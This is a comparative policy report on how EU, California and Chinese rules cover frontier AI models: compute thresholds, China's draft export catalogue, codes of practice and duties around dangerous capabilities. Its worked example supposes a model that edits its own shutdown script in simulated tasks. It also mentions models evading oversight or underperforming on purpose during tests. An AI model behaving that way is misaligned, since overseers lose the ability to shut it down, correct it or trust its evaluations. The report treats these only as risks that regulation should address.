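Anyone can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers. Training processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. So the total is roughly

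compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 training tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is 80% above the EU threshold and less than a fifth of California's. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 1.7 × 10^14 tokens, more than five times as many.

Counting only active parameters makes a large difference. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for any token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

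The formula covers only pre-training. A developer that also generates synthetic data or does a lot of reinforcement learning has to add the operations used for that work, which outsiders usually can't see.

### China's test of public service

China's Interim Measures have no threshold for compute, parameters or revenue. They do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The filing requirement applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots.

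A small company with a modest chatbot therefore has to go through the CAC before launch, while a company that sells a far more capable model only to factories may not. Lawfare describes registration as a condition of survival for Chinese developers and criticizes English-language work on export controls for largely ignoring it. A test of public access suits rules aimed mainly at content, but it is a poor way to find the models most likely to help with a weapon or escape control. It does cover every popular product, including ones that no compute threshold would catch.

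China's Framework addresses developers as well as services, but it is guidance and sets no size threshold for developers. Until October 2026, no Chinese rule discussed here covered models based on their computing power.

### Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). The announcement proposes adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

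荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article, set out the technical limits in the draft. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capabilities at the world's leading level, meaning a global rank in the top ten.

Other tests in the draft don't depend on model size. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by an account linked to the state broadcaster, stressed that these rules would apply to a model however small it was. The draft would also restrict agents based on performance. One threshold covers planning technology that can break a task into a chain of at least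 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the steps. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together at once, finishing within twice the time a single agent needs and agreeing at least 85% of the time. Agents that meet these thresholds would be banned from export if they are mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

The revised catalogue is a draft, open to public comment until 15 November 2026, so its limits may change. Once the final version takes effect, a company would need a licence to export a restricted technology and could not export a banned one. The registration requirement has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting anything on the draft list, a company must register the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value with the ministry.

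Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October must also be registered. The procedure seems light so far. According to 玉渊谭天's commentary, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered and then published or licensed their models overseas within a week. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account's assurance that AI companies could continue commercialising as usual.

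*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson said some of the listed technologies, such as AI that generates and mutates malicious code, could endanger national and common human security if non-state actors obtained them. The spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, which is similar to the reasoning behind EU and California rules.

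That explanation fits the draft's export ban on malicious code and its restrictions on AI that helps to find software flaws. It fits the three tests for large models less well, because the rules for those models would protect control over the technology much more than they would limit what people can do with it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that the proposals cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs. A foreign criminal could therefore still query a model with 2 trillion parameters through an API, while a foreign hospital that wanted the same model on its own servers would need the exporter to get permission. Deployment on the exporter's own cloud abroad would get an automatic licence.

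荣's article gives a more convincing account of the motive. The company behind Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion or more. China's economic planning agency blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. The registration triggers for foreign ownership and licensing would have applied to a deal like this earlier. Safety may still have mattered to the drafters, but the tests would select the country's most valuable models whether or not anyone had found them dangerous, and the tests don't require anyone to look for dangers.

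The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 set a precedent for using 10^26 operations to control exports. It would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than that, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Six developers under the tests

The table applies the tests to six companies' largest models. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so entries marked "est." are estimates. The last column shows whether a model meets a draft test. A company whose model meets it may not need a licence, because the draft excludes technology that is already public.

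| Developer | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) | Revenue above $500 million (California) | Public service in mainland China | China's draft export tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (est.) | Yes (est.) | Yes | No | Not Chinese technology |
| Anthropic | Yes (est.) | Yes (est.) | Yes | No | Not Chinese technology |
| Mistral | Probably (est.) | Probably not (est.) | Probably not in 2025 (est.) | No | Not Chinese technology |
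| Moonshot | Probably (est.) | Probably not (est.) | Probably not in 2025 (est.) | Yes | Yes, by parameters |
| DeepSeek | Close to the line (est.) | Probably not (est.) | Unclear; depends on affiliates | Yes | Yes, by rank |
| Alibaba | Probably (est.) | Probably not (est.) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by parameters |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from 2023 and 2024 were already near the EU threshold, and both companies have scaled up since. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered by that law. Mistral's Large 2, from 2024, had 123 billion parameters, all of them active. Training it on 3 × 10^13 tokens, which is a guess, would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

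Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). About 3.2% of parameters were active in Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, and about 5.5% in DeepSeek's V3. If the newer models have a similar share of active parameters and their developers used 3 × 10^13 tokens, pre-training a model with 2 trillion parameters would have taken between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26 with the same data, the model would need 28% of its parameters active. Heavy reinforcement learning could still raise the total for either model.

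DeepSeek's V4-Pro is the closest case. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to 荣, so it falls short of China's parameter test, but the draft still covers it because it ranks in the world's top ten. The same assumptions put its pre-training between 0.9 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the EU threshold. Whether the EU's presumption applies could depend on training records that only DeepSeek holds. DeepSeek's entry in the revenue column is also uncertain, because its founder controls a hedge fund whose income would count if the two companies are affiliates.

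Alibaba's shopping and cloud businesses earn many times the revenue set by California's test, but that has no effect while its models stay below 10^26 operations. If one of its models exceeded that threshold, Alibaba would immediately have to meet all of California's requirements. Moonshot would have to meet only the lighter ones for the same model until its yearly revenue passed $500 million.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

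Companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. California's SB 53 covers internal use most clearly. It applies to a developer from the start of training, and it requires large developers to address the risks of internal use in their published frameworks, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

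The revenue test is again the weak point. The laboratory with five billion dollars from investors and no sales would not have to publish a framework or send summaries, and it would have no release report to publish because it had released nothing. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but until one happened, the state might know almost nothing about the model.

In the EU, the duties fall on providers, meaning companies that place a model on the market. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The laboratory described earlier, which uses thousands of copies of an unreleased model to design its successors, would call this an internal process. The AI Office could answer that the work is essential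 to the company's products because the next one depends on it. Both readings are plausible, and lawyers also dispute how far the Act's separate exemption for research extends.

If a company does plan to release the model, its duty to assess risks also covers the internal period before release, because the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run. The gap in EU law is therefore narrow, though the models in it could be the most powerful ones.

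China's Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, however heavily it uses them. The draft export rules could cover such a model only if the technology left the country. For example, a Chinese company that installed an unreleased model with 2 trillion parameters on a foreign customer's servers would have to register the export under current rules and would need a licence under the draft.

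### Whether compute is still a useful test

Critics of compute thresholds point out that capability no longer depends so closely on the size of a training run. The standard example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it by using reinforcement learning to train its V3 model to reason step by step before answering. It reported that this extra stage cost about $294,000 in rented computing, compared with $5.6 million for V3's main run. With roughly 5% more spending, a model well below the EU threshold came to rival OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time in mathematics and programming. Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this does little good when a small amount can improve a model so much.

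Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and gets much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. The AI Act counts the operations that produce synthetic data for the student, but these are few compared with the operations that trained the teacher. Neither law counts computing used after release, when a model may reason for hours over one problem or run as thousands of copies.

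One reply is that R1 was an early case and that leading developers now use far more computing for reinforcement learning. xAI reported in July 2025 that it had used roughly as much for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. At that scale, the extra training adds enough to the total to push models over the thresholds sooner. This is a good answer for the largest companies, but not for a smaller developer that copies their methods with little computing.

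Defenders also argue that a distilled model needs a teacher, so a dangerous new ability will usually appear first in a large model whose developer is already supervised. Regulators would then learn of the danger before it spread. This argument depends on how quickly the ability spreads and on whether the same regulator supervises the student model's developer. If a company in Hangzhou distilled a model from San Francisco, SB 53 would not require anyone to warn the CAC.

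A third defence is that a developer can calculate compute before the model exists, while the alternatives have their own problems. China's parameter test measures a model's size on disk, but a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters can take less compute to train than a conventional model a tenth as large. The top-ten test is closer to what regulators care about, but its result depends heavily on which ranking the ministry uses and when it checks. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* noted that in July 2026 Kimi K3 beat every rival in a blind test of web page coding. That result is little evidence of what the model can do in biology. A model can also drop out of the top ten because competitors release better ones, even though it is as dangerous as before.

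Thresholds can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models will exceed 10^25 operations, and each provider will have to argue that its model should not be covered or take on duties meant for frontier models. The Commission can raise the threshold, but that would make it easier for a capable model trained with less compute to fall below it.

Compute works better as a first filter than as the final test, and the EU is the only one of the three regimes that uses it that way for safety duties. If a model like R1 worried the Commission, the Commission could designate it for those duties based on its benchmarks and number of users. California's attorney general cannot do this, however capable the model, and would have to wait for the legislature to change the definition. The fixed definition does give companies some predictability.

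## What is binding law and what is advice

The documents in these regimes differ in what happens to a company that ignores them. Statutes bind everyone they cover, as do regulations and ministerial rules with legal force, and an authority can penalise a company for breaking them. An official route to compliance is an optional document. If a company follows it, the regulator accepts this as evidence that the company meets a statute. A company that doesn't follow it must prove compliance another way.

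A technical standard is a detailed specification. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines international standards as documents that recognised bodies approve after building consensus and revise every few years. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Guidance is official advice, and ignoring it is not illegal.

| Legal force | EU | California | China |
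|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or binding rule | AI Act, Chapter V | SB 53 | Cybersecurity Law; Interim Measures; labelling rules |
| Official route to compliance | Code of Practice | None | National standard on generative AI services, as used in filing |
| Technical standard | None yet for general-purpose models | Existing standards, which large developers must address in their frameworks | Mandatory labelling standard; many recommended standards |
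| Guidance | Commission guidelines of July 2025 | None | China's Framework |

Pledges have less force than any of these. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described the accord that US technology companies signed in September 2026 as "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it as law. Chinese companies have a comparable pledge, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework of July 2025. According to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), it added the prevention of frontier AI risks to an industry pledge from December 2024. The state think tank leading the project planned to follow up with disclosure and testing, but signatories that do nothing face no legal consequences.

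### How signing the EU Code changes a company's position

The AI Act binds the providers it covers whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. Signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. These are European standards, and once the EU has formally recognised them, companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models, so the Code is the only official route to showing compliance.

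The European Commission focuses on checking whether signatories adhere to the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that hasn't signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the company is doing.

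Suppose the Code calls for outside evaluators and a company uses only its own staff. If the company signed the Code, the AI Office can start from the broken commitment. If it did not sign, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own staff provide adequate assurance. In both cases the Commission can fine the company only for breaching the Act, since the Code creates no offences of its own. But companies that rejected the Code are still measured against it in the gap analysis, so they gain less by refusing to sign than they might expect.

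Signing the Code is also a light commitment, because a company can withdraw at any time. It can opt out of a single chapter, but it then loses the easier way to show compliance with that chapter's duties. When the Code was new, the Commission said that it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time to implement everything. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decline to sign an updated version, for example if it is stricter. The duties in the Act would still apply to them.

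In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

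None of the leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, was on the list. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, did sign a separate EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content, as did Meta, according to the European Commission. About 190 organisations had signed that code by early August 2026, but no Chinese model developer had, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张颖, 2026). In 张颖's account, signing would help Chinese developers in Europe but could bring them into conflict with Chinese limits on sending frontier weights abroad. Not signing raises their compliance costs and leaves them without influence over how the rules develop.

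The lack of Chinese signatures on the Code matters because European companies already use Chinese models. 张颖 gives the example of Siemens, which is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product management software. If Alibaba has placed a covered model on the EU market, the Act binds it whether or not it has signed the Code. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* notes that most of the relevant providers have signed, and that the AI Office prefers to hold technical talks with companies before using its formal powers. Those talks will be harder with developers that have not accepted the Code as a starting point.

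### California's law and the developers' own words

SB 53 is a statute, so the companies it covers cannot opt out, but it leaves much of the substance to them. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must address, and the company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. The company must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but the law does not require any particular standard.

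Under California's SB 53, a company that violates its own published framework breaks state law. Suppose one developer promises an independent biology test before every release and another promises only to consider one. If both release a model without the test, only the first has violated SB 53, although the danger to the public may be the same.

This gives lawyers a reason to remove firm promises from the text. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. But customers, employees and journalists read these documents too, and a visibly empty framework would embarrass the company. Several companies had also published detailed frameworks before the law existed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve that did so after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and examines what the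 documents commit each company to do. It uses 65 weighted criteria, which suggests that clear obligations are hard to extract from this kind of text.

In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. They disagreed about whether the framework OpenAI had written required extra safeguards for that model. An ambiguous sentence in the framework would have been a minor drafting fault if the document were voluntary, but under SB 53 it became a question of law.

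Still, this arrangement gives legal force to promises that would otherwise have none. If one of the companies at the White House copied a pledge from the September accord into its California framework, the state's attorney general could enforce that pledge.

### How Chinese guidance becomes a requirement

China's Framework contains no penalties, and its stated purpose has hardly changed since 2024. TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers, and in the preface to version 3.0 it said it hoped to build "practical consensus" on preventing and managing AI risks. The CAC could have issued binding rules instead, as it did with the Interim Measures in 2023. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox", useful mainly as groundwork for more detailed rules.

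Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework that a US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published in January 2023. Both are voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. This can happen in several steps:

1. TC260 names a risk in the Framework and recommends a countermeasure.
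2. TC260 puts the subject into a plan for new standards and invites organisations to help draft one.
3. After consultation, the state approves the text as a national standard. A standard with the prefix "GB" is mandatory, while one with "GB/T" is recommended.
4. The CAC or another regulator ties the standard to a legal duty, or asks companies about it during filing and inspections.

The process can start quickly. TC260 published a draft plan of AI safety standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the Framework. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, linked that standard to the Framework's grading principles.

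A recommended standard can become compulsory in practice because companies need to follow it for filing. In February 2024, several months before the Framework existed, TC260 issued a technical document on the basic security of generative AI services. It was formally neither a law nor a mandatory standard, but companies that wanted to file a chatbot had to use it for their security assessment. The document called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. It also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A revised version became a recommended national standard, in force since November 2025.

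An official request can also give advice some force, even without a standard. Under the Interim Measures, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. An inspector could use the Framework to decide what to ask. A company that will need the CAC's approval for its next product has a strong reason to give a satisfactory answer.

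Officials also talk to companies before they publish rules. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce had been leading closed-door discussions since June about restricting foreign access to advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were involved, and no rule had been published. The draft export restrictions followed in October. This example is from trade policy, but it shows that Chinese developers can learn what the state wants months before a draft rule appears.

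### Labels made the passage, weapons data did not

In September 2024, version 1.0 of the Framework called for rules and standards on labelling AI-generated content, and both followed. Since 1 September 2025, binding measures from the CAC and three other government bodies have required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata. A mandatory standard written by TC260 specifies how to make the labels. Regulators enforce these rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found that enforcement had intensified during the year and that labelling requirements were one of the main reasons.

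The Framework was only partly responsible, though. China had required labels on some synthetic content since January 2023, and the CAC published its draft labelling measures five days after version 1.0 came out. The Framework may have helped to organise the standards work, but the regulator clearly wanted these rules anyway and would probably have made labelling compulsory without it.

In version 2.0, TC260 recommended keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets, but no binding rule or mandatory standard discussed here requires this. The 2024 document on generative AI services told providers to pay attention to the possibility that models could help make biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy themselves, but none of these was among the 31 risks that its tests had to cover. A company could therefore fail the assessment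 because its chatbot gave too many politically unacceptable answers, but the required tests would not show whether the chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen.

TC260's plans have not closed this gap. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that technical standards plans included frontier risks early in 2025. A year later, as *AI Safety in China #26* reported, TC260 published six priorities for 2026, and none was specifically about weapons or loss of control. The priorities included risk grading, agent safety and safety guardrails, and work on any of these could eventually produce a requirement covering those risks. A standard on emergency response to AI incidents went further than most, but *AI Safety in China #23* found that it mentions frontier risks only briefly.

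Loss of control has better prospects because it overlaps with the safety of agents, which companies are already selling. A TC260 report proposed eight new standards for agents and prioritised six for the next one to two years, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The TC260 report recommends measures including limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. It mostly covers everyday failures, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but a standard requiring ordinary office agents to stop on command would also be useful for more dangerous ones.

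### The AI provision in the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 January 2026 China has also had a provision on AI in a national statute, the amended Cybersecurity Law. The first paragraph of Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). A second paragraph supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

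The state makes all of these commitments. Article 20 does not require a developer to test a model, report an incident or keep a shutdown mechanism, so a company cannot easily violate it. Concordia AI concluded that the clause introduced no new legal requirements. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor whose newspaper article Cowhig translated, considers it more significant because it puts into statute a balance between development and security that had previously appeared only in scattered regulations.

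Both readings are partly right, because the clause imposes no duty on developers today but gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules on monitoring and assessing AI risks. That basis helps a ministry drafting a regulation, but it would matter less if China passed the general AI law that officials have discussed.

### Whether the Framework is only words

The evidence for this view is strongest on the worst risks. TC260 promises only to study consensus norms for catastrophic risk, and the measure on weapons data has remained advice through two editions of the document. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, found that the authorities were still focused mainly on information security and politically sensitive content, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. President Xi Jinping mentioned losing control of AI in a speech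 there in July. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, called this his first known mention of losing control specifically for AI, but cautioned that it did not clearly show concern about misaligned models in the sense safety researchers use.

The claim is wrong, however, about the Framework as a whole. The grading principles have led to work on a national standard, and agent safety is on TC260's list of priorities. SESEC predicted in 2024 that new Chinese standards would largely follow the Framework, and the standards plan of January 2025 confirmed this. In November 2026, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg reporting, described planned safety standards that would address the danger of AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable. If those standards include a mandatory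 test for loss of control, the Framework will have mattered a great deal, but for now a Chinese developer can release a model without such a test.

### Whether guidance works like an order

At the other extreme, some observers argue that advice from a Chinese regulator is effectively an order. There is good evidence for this where the regulator controls access to the market. For example, companies followed TC260's 2024 document on generative AI because they could not file without doing so. Asia Society also reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, which suggests they pay close attention to what officials check.

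This argument has limits, because a laboratory that treats safety as compliance will address the risks that the assessment tests for and may do little about others. In November 2025, more than a year after version 1.0 of the Framework warned about automated cyberweapons, a major state think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, as AI Safety in China reported. If the Framework had worked like an order, its warning should have had more effect by then.

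Companies sometimes take the kinds of measures TC260 recommends. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi model. It is hard to tell whether Moonshot did so because of the Framework, a private conversation with an official or its own judgment. The CAC names the services that pass filing but does not explain its refusals, so outsiders cannot see whether it has ever held back a model because of a weapons or control risk.

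How much a Chinese recommendation matters in practice therefore seems to depend on whether officials check for compliance before launch. They check political content thoroughly, but there is little sign that they check whether a model helps with weapons or resists shutdown. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* suggests that China could require every frontier developer to publish a safety policy, test for dangerous capabilities and take the precautions it promises, much as California now does. TC260 cannot impose this by revising the Framework again, so it would take a binding rule from the CAC or a new law.

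## What developers must do about dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer discovers during training that its new model can help a novice grow a pathogen. EU rules require the developer to reduce that risk to a level it can justify to the AI Office. California requires it to follow its own published plan and give the public a summary of what it found. China's compulsory pre-launch checks would probably miss the problem, although several voluntary documents recommend that developers look for it.

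A hypothetical company can illustrate these duties from training to release. It has annual revenue of $2 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it to the public through a chatbot and an API. In the company's tests, the model helps people with no laboratory training rescue failed cultures about as well as an experienced technician would. In some simulated tasks, it also edits the script that should shut it down. Hardly any company could launch one model in all three markets, so the example for China uses a Chinese company that has trained the same model.

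The EU column of the table includes steps from the Code of Practice. Companies that haven't signed the Code can replace those steps with equivalent measures of their own.

| Stage | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission; finish a safety framework; run lighter tests at set points | Publish a safety framework and follow it; send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use | Use lawful training data; no binding duty to test for dangerous capabilities |
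| Before release | Evaluate the model fully, with outside evaluators; decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable | Carry out the tests and reviews that the framework promises | Pass a security assessment and file the service with the CAC |
| At release | Give the AI Office a model report | Publish a transparency report | Display the filing details; label AI-generated content |
| After release | Monitor the model and update the report | Review the framework every year | Stop unlawful output; cooperate with inspections |

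### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that every general-purpose provider has. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers.

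Security is on the list because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. One such theft could undo most of the benefit of months spent training a chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens.

The duty to mitigate is the most demanding, but the Act does not specify how far providers must reduce the risk. It sets no maximum probability of an outbreak or maximum score on a biology test. A provider could argue that blocking the most obvious questions is enough, the AI Office could disagree, and the text of Article 55 would not resolve the dispute.

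### How the Code turns the duties into a process

The company in the example would notify the Commission before training, since 2 × 10^26 operations is twenty times the EU threshold. Under the Code, it then has four weeks to finish a safety and security framework and must send the AI Office a full copy within five business days of finishing it.

The framework covers the company's whole process, including when it will test models that are still in training. The company can schedule these tests by compute, elapsed time or the number of people with access, and they can be lighter than the full evaluation before release. Early testing is worthwhile because a company that first looks for dangerous abilities a week before launch already has staff using the model and a launch date that is hard to move.

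Most of the difficult judgments concern the risk tiers. For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. For biology, the company might measure the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks with the model's help. Suppose the top tier begins at 50 per cent and 42 per cent of novices succeed. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, so the company can't simply conclude that the model is below the tier. If its testers believe better prompting could add ten percentage points, the plausible figure is 52 per cent, and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier.

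The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable. If one isn't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict the release, or withhold the model. For the biology risk, it could add a filter that blocks questions about culturing dangerous organisms and hire people to look for ways around it. A filter wouldn't help with the shutdown script, so the company might instead retrain the model, remove its permission to change system files, or run a separate program that monitors its actions.

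The Code also requires testers to try to draw out whatever a determined criminal could get from the model, and to guard against the model underperforming on purpose. Asking a few direct questions and recording the refusals would not be enough.

By default, the company needs independent outside evaluators as well as its own testers. It can go without them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the full process, or if the company has searched properly, found nobody qualified, and allows for the extra uncertainty. The exemption for failed searches could matter a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model for weapons risks. The AI Office is still deciding who counts as qualified. In 2026 it chose 20 organisations for a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*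 (2026) notes that Concordia was one of them.

By the day of release, the company gives the AI Office a model report. The report covers the model's intended behaviour, test results, safeguards, any outside evaluators' findings, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time. The company can release the model the day it submits the report, because it does not need the AI Office's approval. For its most capable models, the company has to update the report at least every six months.

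One weakness is that the company writes its own tiers and judges its own model against them, so it could set the top biology tier just above its model's score. But it has to explain that choice to the AI Office, which can tell it the explanation isn't good enough. Such objections will probably come first in the technical talks with providers, which the European Commission expects to continue and perhaps intensify now that its enforcement powers apply.

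### California asks for a plan and honest reports

A frontier developer with $2 billion in revenue is a "large frontier developer" under SB 53, so it must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also review the framework at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

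When it releases a model, every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's supported languages, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in the system card, the technical summary that many companies already publish with a model. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, as long as they describe what they removed and explain why.

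The company in the example would have to summarise its biology results, because the statute lists expert-level help with a biological weapon among the ways a model could lead to a catastrophe. A short paragraph might be enough, since the law doesn't specify how much detail is required. A reader would have trouble telling a thorough assessment from a thin one described well.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary would cover the model's editing of shutdown scripts only if the company had assessed where that behavior might lead, because the clause doesn't itself require an assessment. That requirement has to come from the company's own framework, so a company with a vague framework could have little to report.

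SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. If a developer had the 42 per cent result on file and an executive told a conference that the model could not help anyone make a weapon, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The prohibition applies to frontier developers of every size, but according to Morrison Foerster, only large ones face the fine.

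### What SB 53 does not require

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company could report that its model gives novices expert help with pathogens, explain that it thinks the medical benefits outweigh the risk, and release the model, as long as its own framework allowed this. A signatory to the EU Code could make the same argument, but would have to persuade the AI Office that the remaining risk was acceptable.

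The law doesn't require outside testing either. Brookings includes independent assessments in its list of what the frameworks must contain, but the statute only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties. A company that never used them could say so and comply, though publishing that might embarrass it.

California does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and they can publish the transparency report at the same time as the model. At the federal level, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that rejects mandatory licensing and tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Under the scheme, developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release,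 mainly for cybersecurity purposes.

### China's assessment before launch

Of the three companies, only the Chinese one would need official approval before launching its chatbot, but the assessment behind that decision mainly concerns content. TC260's 2024 document on generative AI services sorts its 31 risks into five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical information.

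The 2024 document requires more test questions on values and discrimination than on other risks. A company needs at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the groups on values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 850 and 280 questions, and the company can choose how to make up the rest of the required 2,000. It must also check its training data, and it may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful.

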